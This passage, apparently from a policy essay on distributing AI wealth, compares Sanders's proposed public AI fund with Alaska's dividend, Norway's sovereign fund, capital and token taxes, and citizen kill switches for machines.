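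The administration had already taken stakes in more than a dozen other companies, including 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July. Trump called for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

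The children's accounts, called Trump Accounts, are further along. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that at the end of November SpaceX and Elon Musk promised two SpaceX shares to every active account. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that one of Anthropic's founders was planning a large donation, according to *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

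These accounts are the closest thing the United States has to universal basic capital, but they fall far short of replacing a wage. At a return of 8 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $4,000 by a child's eighteenth birthday. A forty-year-old nurse who loses her job gets nothing from them. Musk's gift is also philanthropy, so he decides who gets it and how much. Because his own shares carry extra votes, he gives up almost no control over SpaceX.

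### Taxing capital or tokens

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect the richest families to keep pulling ahead, so they think a single transfer of stock would not be enough. They propose a steep tax on large fortunes, with especially high rates on big inheritances, and a subsidy for small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment at birth. They think taxing inheritances would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on wealth, because people care more about money they will spend themselves than about money they leave behind.

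A bigger difficulty is that owners can take their capital elsewhere. Factories now need skilled workers, which limits where companies can build them, but a fully automated factory could go almost anywhere. Higher returns also let owners shift their capital faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, he puts all his new investment in the other. If he earns 5 percent a year, it takes about a decade before he has twice as much in the second country as in the first, compared with less than a year if he earns 100 percent.

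Other governments can punish a tax haven today because its economy is usually small. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow any country that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would have to be global, and they call their hope that AI will help countries cooperate "tenuous". Owners can't avoid a tax on land by moving it abroad, but natural resources earn too little for a tax on them to be enough on its own.

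A tax on the tokens that AI models process, which Axios mentions as one of several alternatives to government stakes, would be simpler. At GPT-5's 2025 price, a 10 percent tax would raise about 12 cents per million input tokens. The government would collect money even from AI companies that made no profit. But customers would probably pay much of the tax through higher prices, and a company that used AI only in its own laboratories would have no sales to tax. A fixed charge per token could cover that use, though companies might redesign their models to fit more text into each token.

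Either tax could pay for a generous basic income. A token tax would not change who controls the companies. Trammell and Patel's tax could, but only if the government handed out the capital it collected instead of selling it and handing out the cash.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the best-known fund that pays citizens directly. The state began saving part of its oil income in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in Sanders's bill. A family living on the dividend alone would have lost 60 percent of its income between 2022 and 2023.

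For a long time, voters protected the dividend. In 1999 the state asked them whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and about 83 percent said no. But oil prices collapsed in 2014, leaving the state with a large deficit. Alaska has no state income tax, so the government had few other sources of revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which reduced each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022.

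A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that the governor had no right to cut the dividend because the law set a formula for it. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The constitution protects the money saved in the fund but not the dividend, so legislators must approve the payment every year and a governor can veto it, as with spending on roads or schools.

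Voters were angry. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in October 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost. Keeping that promise would have meant deep cuts to public services or new taxes, and the legislature refused to fund it. The state has not paid the full amount under the old formula since 2015.

Alaskans could replace their governor in free elections, and nearly all of them received the dividend, but they still couldn't get their money back. This was partly because many wanted low taxes and good schools as well as a large payment. People who depended on a dividend for all their income would probably fight harder for it, but they would also lose more if they failed.

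Sanders's fund would have the same legal weakness. Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on healthcare, education or housing instead of direct payments. That might be a better use of the money, but nobody could rely on a fixed income from the fund.

### How Norway uses its votes

Norway's fund pays into the government's budget, not directly to citizens. The government may spend about 3 percent of the fund's value each year on hospitals, pensions and everything else in its budget, because that is the long-run return it expects. According to The Fulcrum, the fund holds $2.1 trillion and now contributes more to the budget than oil profits do.

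| Fund | Value | Value per resident | Who votes its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $2.1 trillion | About $375,000 | Staff at the central bank |
| Alaska | $89 billion | About $120,000 | A state corporation and managers it hires |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | About $20,000 | Seven commissioners and their staff |

Norway's fund holds about eighteen times as much per resident as Sanders's fund would start with. Yet 3 percent of it comes to only about $11,000 a person each year, and most Norwegian adults still work.

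Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 percent of all listed shares in the world. Parliament and the finance ministry set its rules, but a branch of the central bank decides how to vote at more than 10,000 company meetings a year. It usually publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so other investors and the Norwegian public can see how it plans to vote.

Norway's public fund publishes its shareholder votes, but this hasn't made it win. In November 2025, when it owned about 1.1 percent of Tesla, it voted against a plan to pay Elon Musk up to $1 trillion in stock. The plan passed with more than three-quarters of the votes cast. At Meta, the fund can't change any result because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Norway generally chooses to keep the fund's stake in a company below 10 percent because it wants to be an investor, not a controlling owner.

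Norway can also refuse to own a company. Under ethical rules in place since 2004, the fund has sold its shares in makers of tobacco and nuclear weapons, among others. In November 2025, however, parliament suspended these exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies, which make up a large part of the fund's value.

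An ordinary Norwegian therefore gets a substantial income from the fund through public services, but has little influence over the companies it invests in. She can vote for a party that would change the fund's rules. The fund might then vote differently at Tesla, but other shareholders would probably still outvote it.

### When the government is a shareholder

The most serious objection to Sanders's fund is that holding half the votes in every leading AI company would put an enormous amount of power in one place. The most likely ways for a few people to come to rule already involve a head of government, and a president whose party controlled both houses of Congress would choose the fund's commissioners from lists written by political allies.

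As safeguards, the bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter and bar it from using them to coordinate companies that compete with each other. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination when directors at rival companies all had the same goals. It also expects companies to care less about having the best product than about their relationship with the White House.

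These are good reasons not to give all the votes to one national commission, but weaker reasons to leave them where they are, since seven founders will have most of the votes at Anthropic. Congress could divide the public stake among fifty state funds, each answerable to different voters. A president would find it much harder to direct all of them, although the people running the funds would also find it harder to agree on anything.

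Another objection is that governments might protect companies they partly own. DeHaven argues that a government can't be a neutral regulator of a business it also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. With a stake in OpenAI, the government would have gained financially from approving the release.

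Governments already have some interest in AI profits because they tax them, and Sanders would order the fund's directors to put safety ahead of profit where the two conflict. But voters might not accept giving up profits for safety. If AI companies earned $10 trillion a year, a safety rule that stopped those profits for one year would cost a family of four its $58,000. Norway's suspension of its ethical rules suggests a democracy can become reluctant to restrict companies when a public fund depends on them, even though Norwegians have far less at stake in any one industry than Americans would have in AI.

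### Companies that leave and people who are left out

A company might try to avoid giving up its stock by moving abroad. Under Sanders's bill, a company that moved would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in their new country would be exempt from this rule. The bill would make it difficult to avoid giving up stock by moving only on paper, but it wouldn't stop someone from starting a new AI company in another country.

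The bill could also discourage investment at home, because the fund would get one new share for every share a company issued later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half public, raises $10 billion by selling new shares. If the money adds $10 billion to the company's value, the fund's half grows from $50 billion to $55 billion, even though it paid nothing. New investors will pay $10 billion only for shares worth that much, so the older private shareholders lose $5 billion. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

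Slower investment would be a real cost, though some supporters might welcome it. Sanders says that Americans should be able to slow AI down.

None of this would help people outside the United States. If Sanders's $350 billion were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get a little over $40. That would not solve the problem, and American voters are unlikely to choose it. Other governments could tax AI services sold in their own countries. They could also buy shares, as Norway has done, but poor countries have little money to buy them. A nurse in Malawi could lose her job to an AI system whose profits supported families in Ohio, and she would have no vote in American elections.

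### Shares and switches of one's own

Giving people shares of their own would make their income harder to take away than Alaska's dividend. A government that cancelled citizens' shares would alarm every other shareholder, because the same property laws protect them all. But a legislature could still halve everyone's stake without cancelling any shares, by making companies issue new ones, as Sanders's bill would.

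Directly owned shares would also give people some influence, though not much individually. If citizens directly owned half of an AI company, a campaign that won over a tenth of them would have 5 percent of the votes, several times what Norway had at Tesla. The campaign would need other shareholders' support to win. Many people would probably let an AI agent vote for them, and few Habermolt users corrected what their agents wrote.

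A kill switch is the only proposal here that would directly replace the strike. If every citizen owned one working robot and could turn it off from home, nurses who thought a hospital was endangering patients could stop the robots in its laundry and offices, as staff once could by walking out. Trammell and Ho admit the idea sounds cartoonish and that a badly designed version would carry immense risks. Hackers might turn off a power station, for example, or a frightened government might seize the switches.

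Citizens' leverage would also shrink unless new machines came with switches. Suppose citizens could turn off half of all machines today, and owners then built only machines without switches. If the number of machines grew by 30 percent a year, citizens could turn off less than 4 percent of them after ten years. A law could require a switch in every new machine, but lawmakers would have to pass it against the wishes of the companies that build the machines and keep checking that the switches worked.
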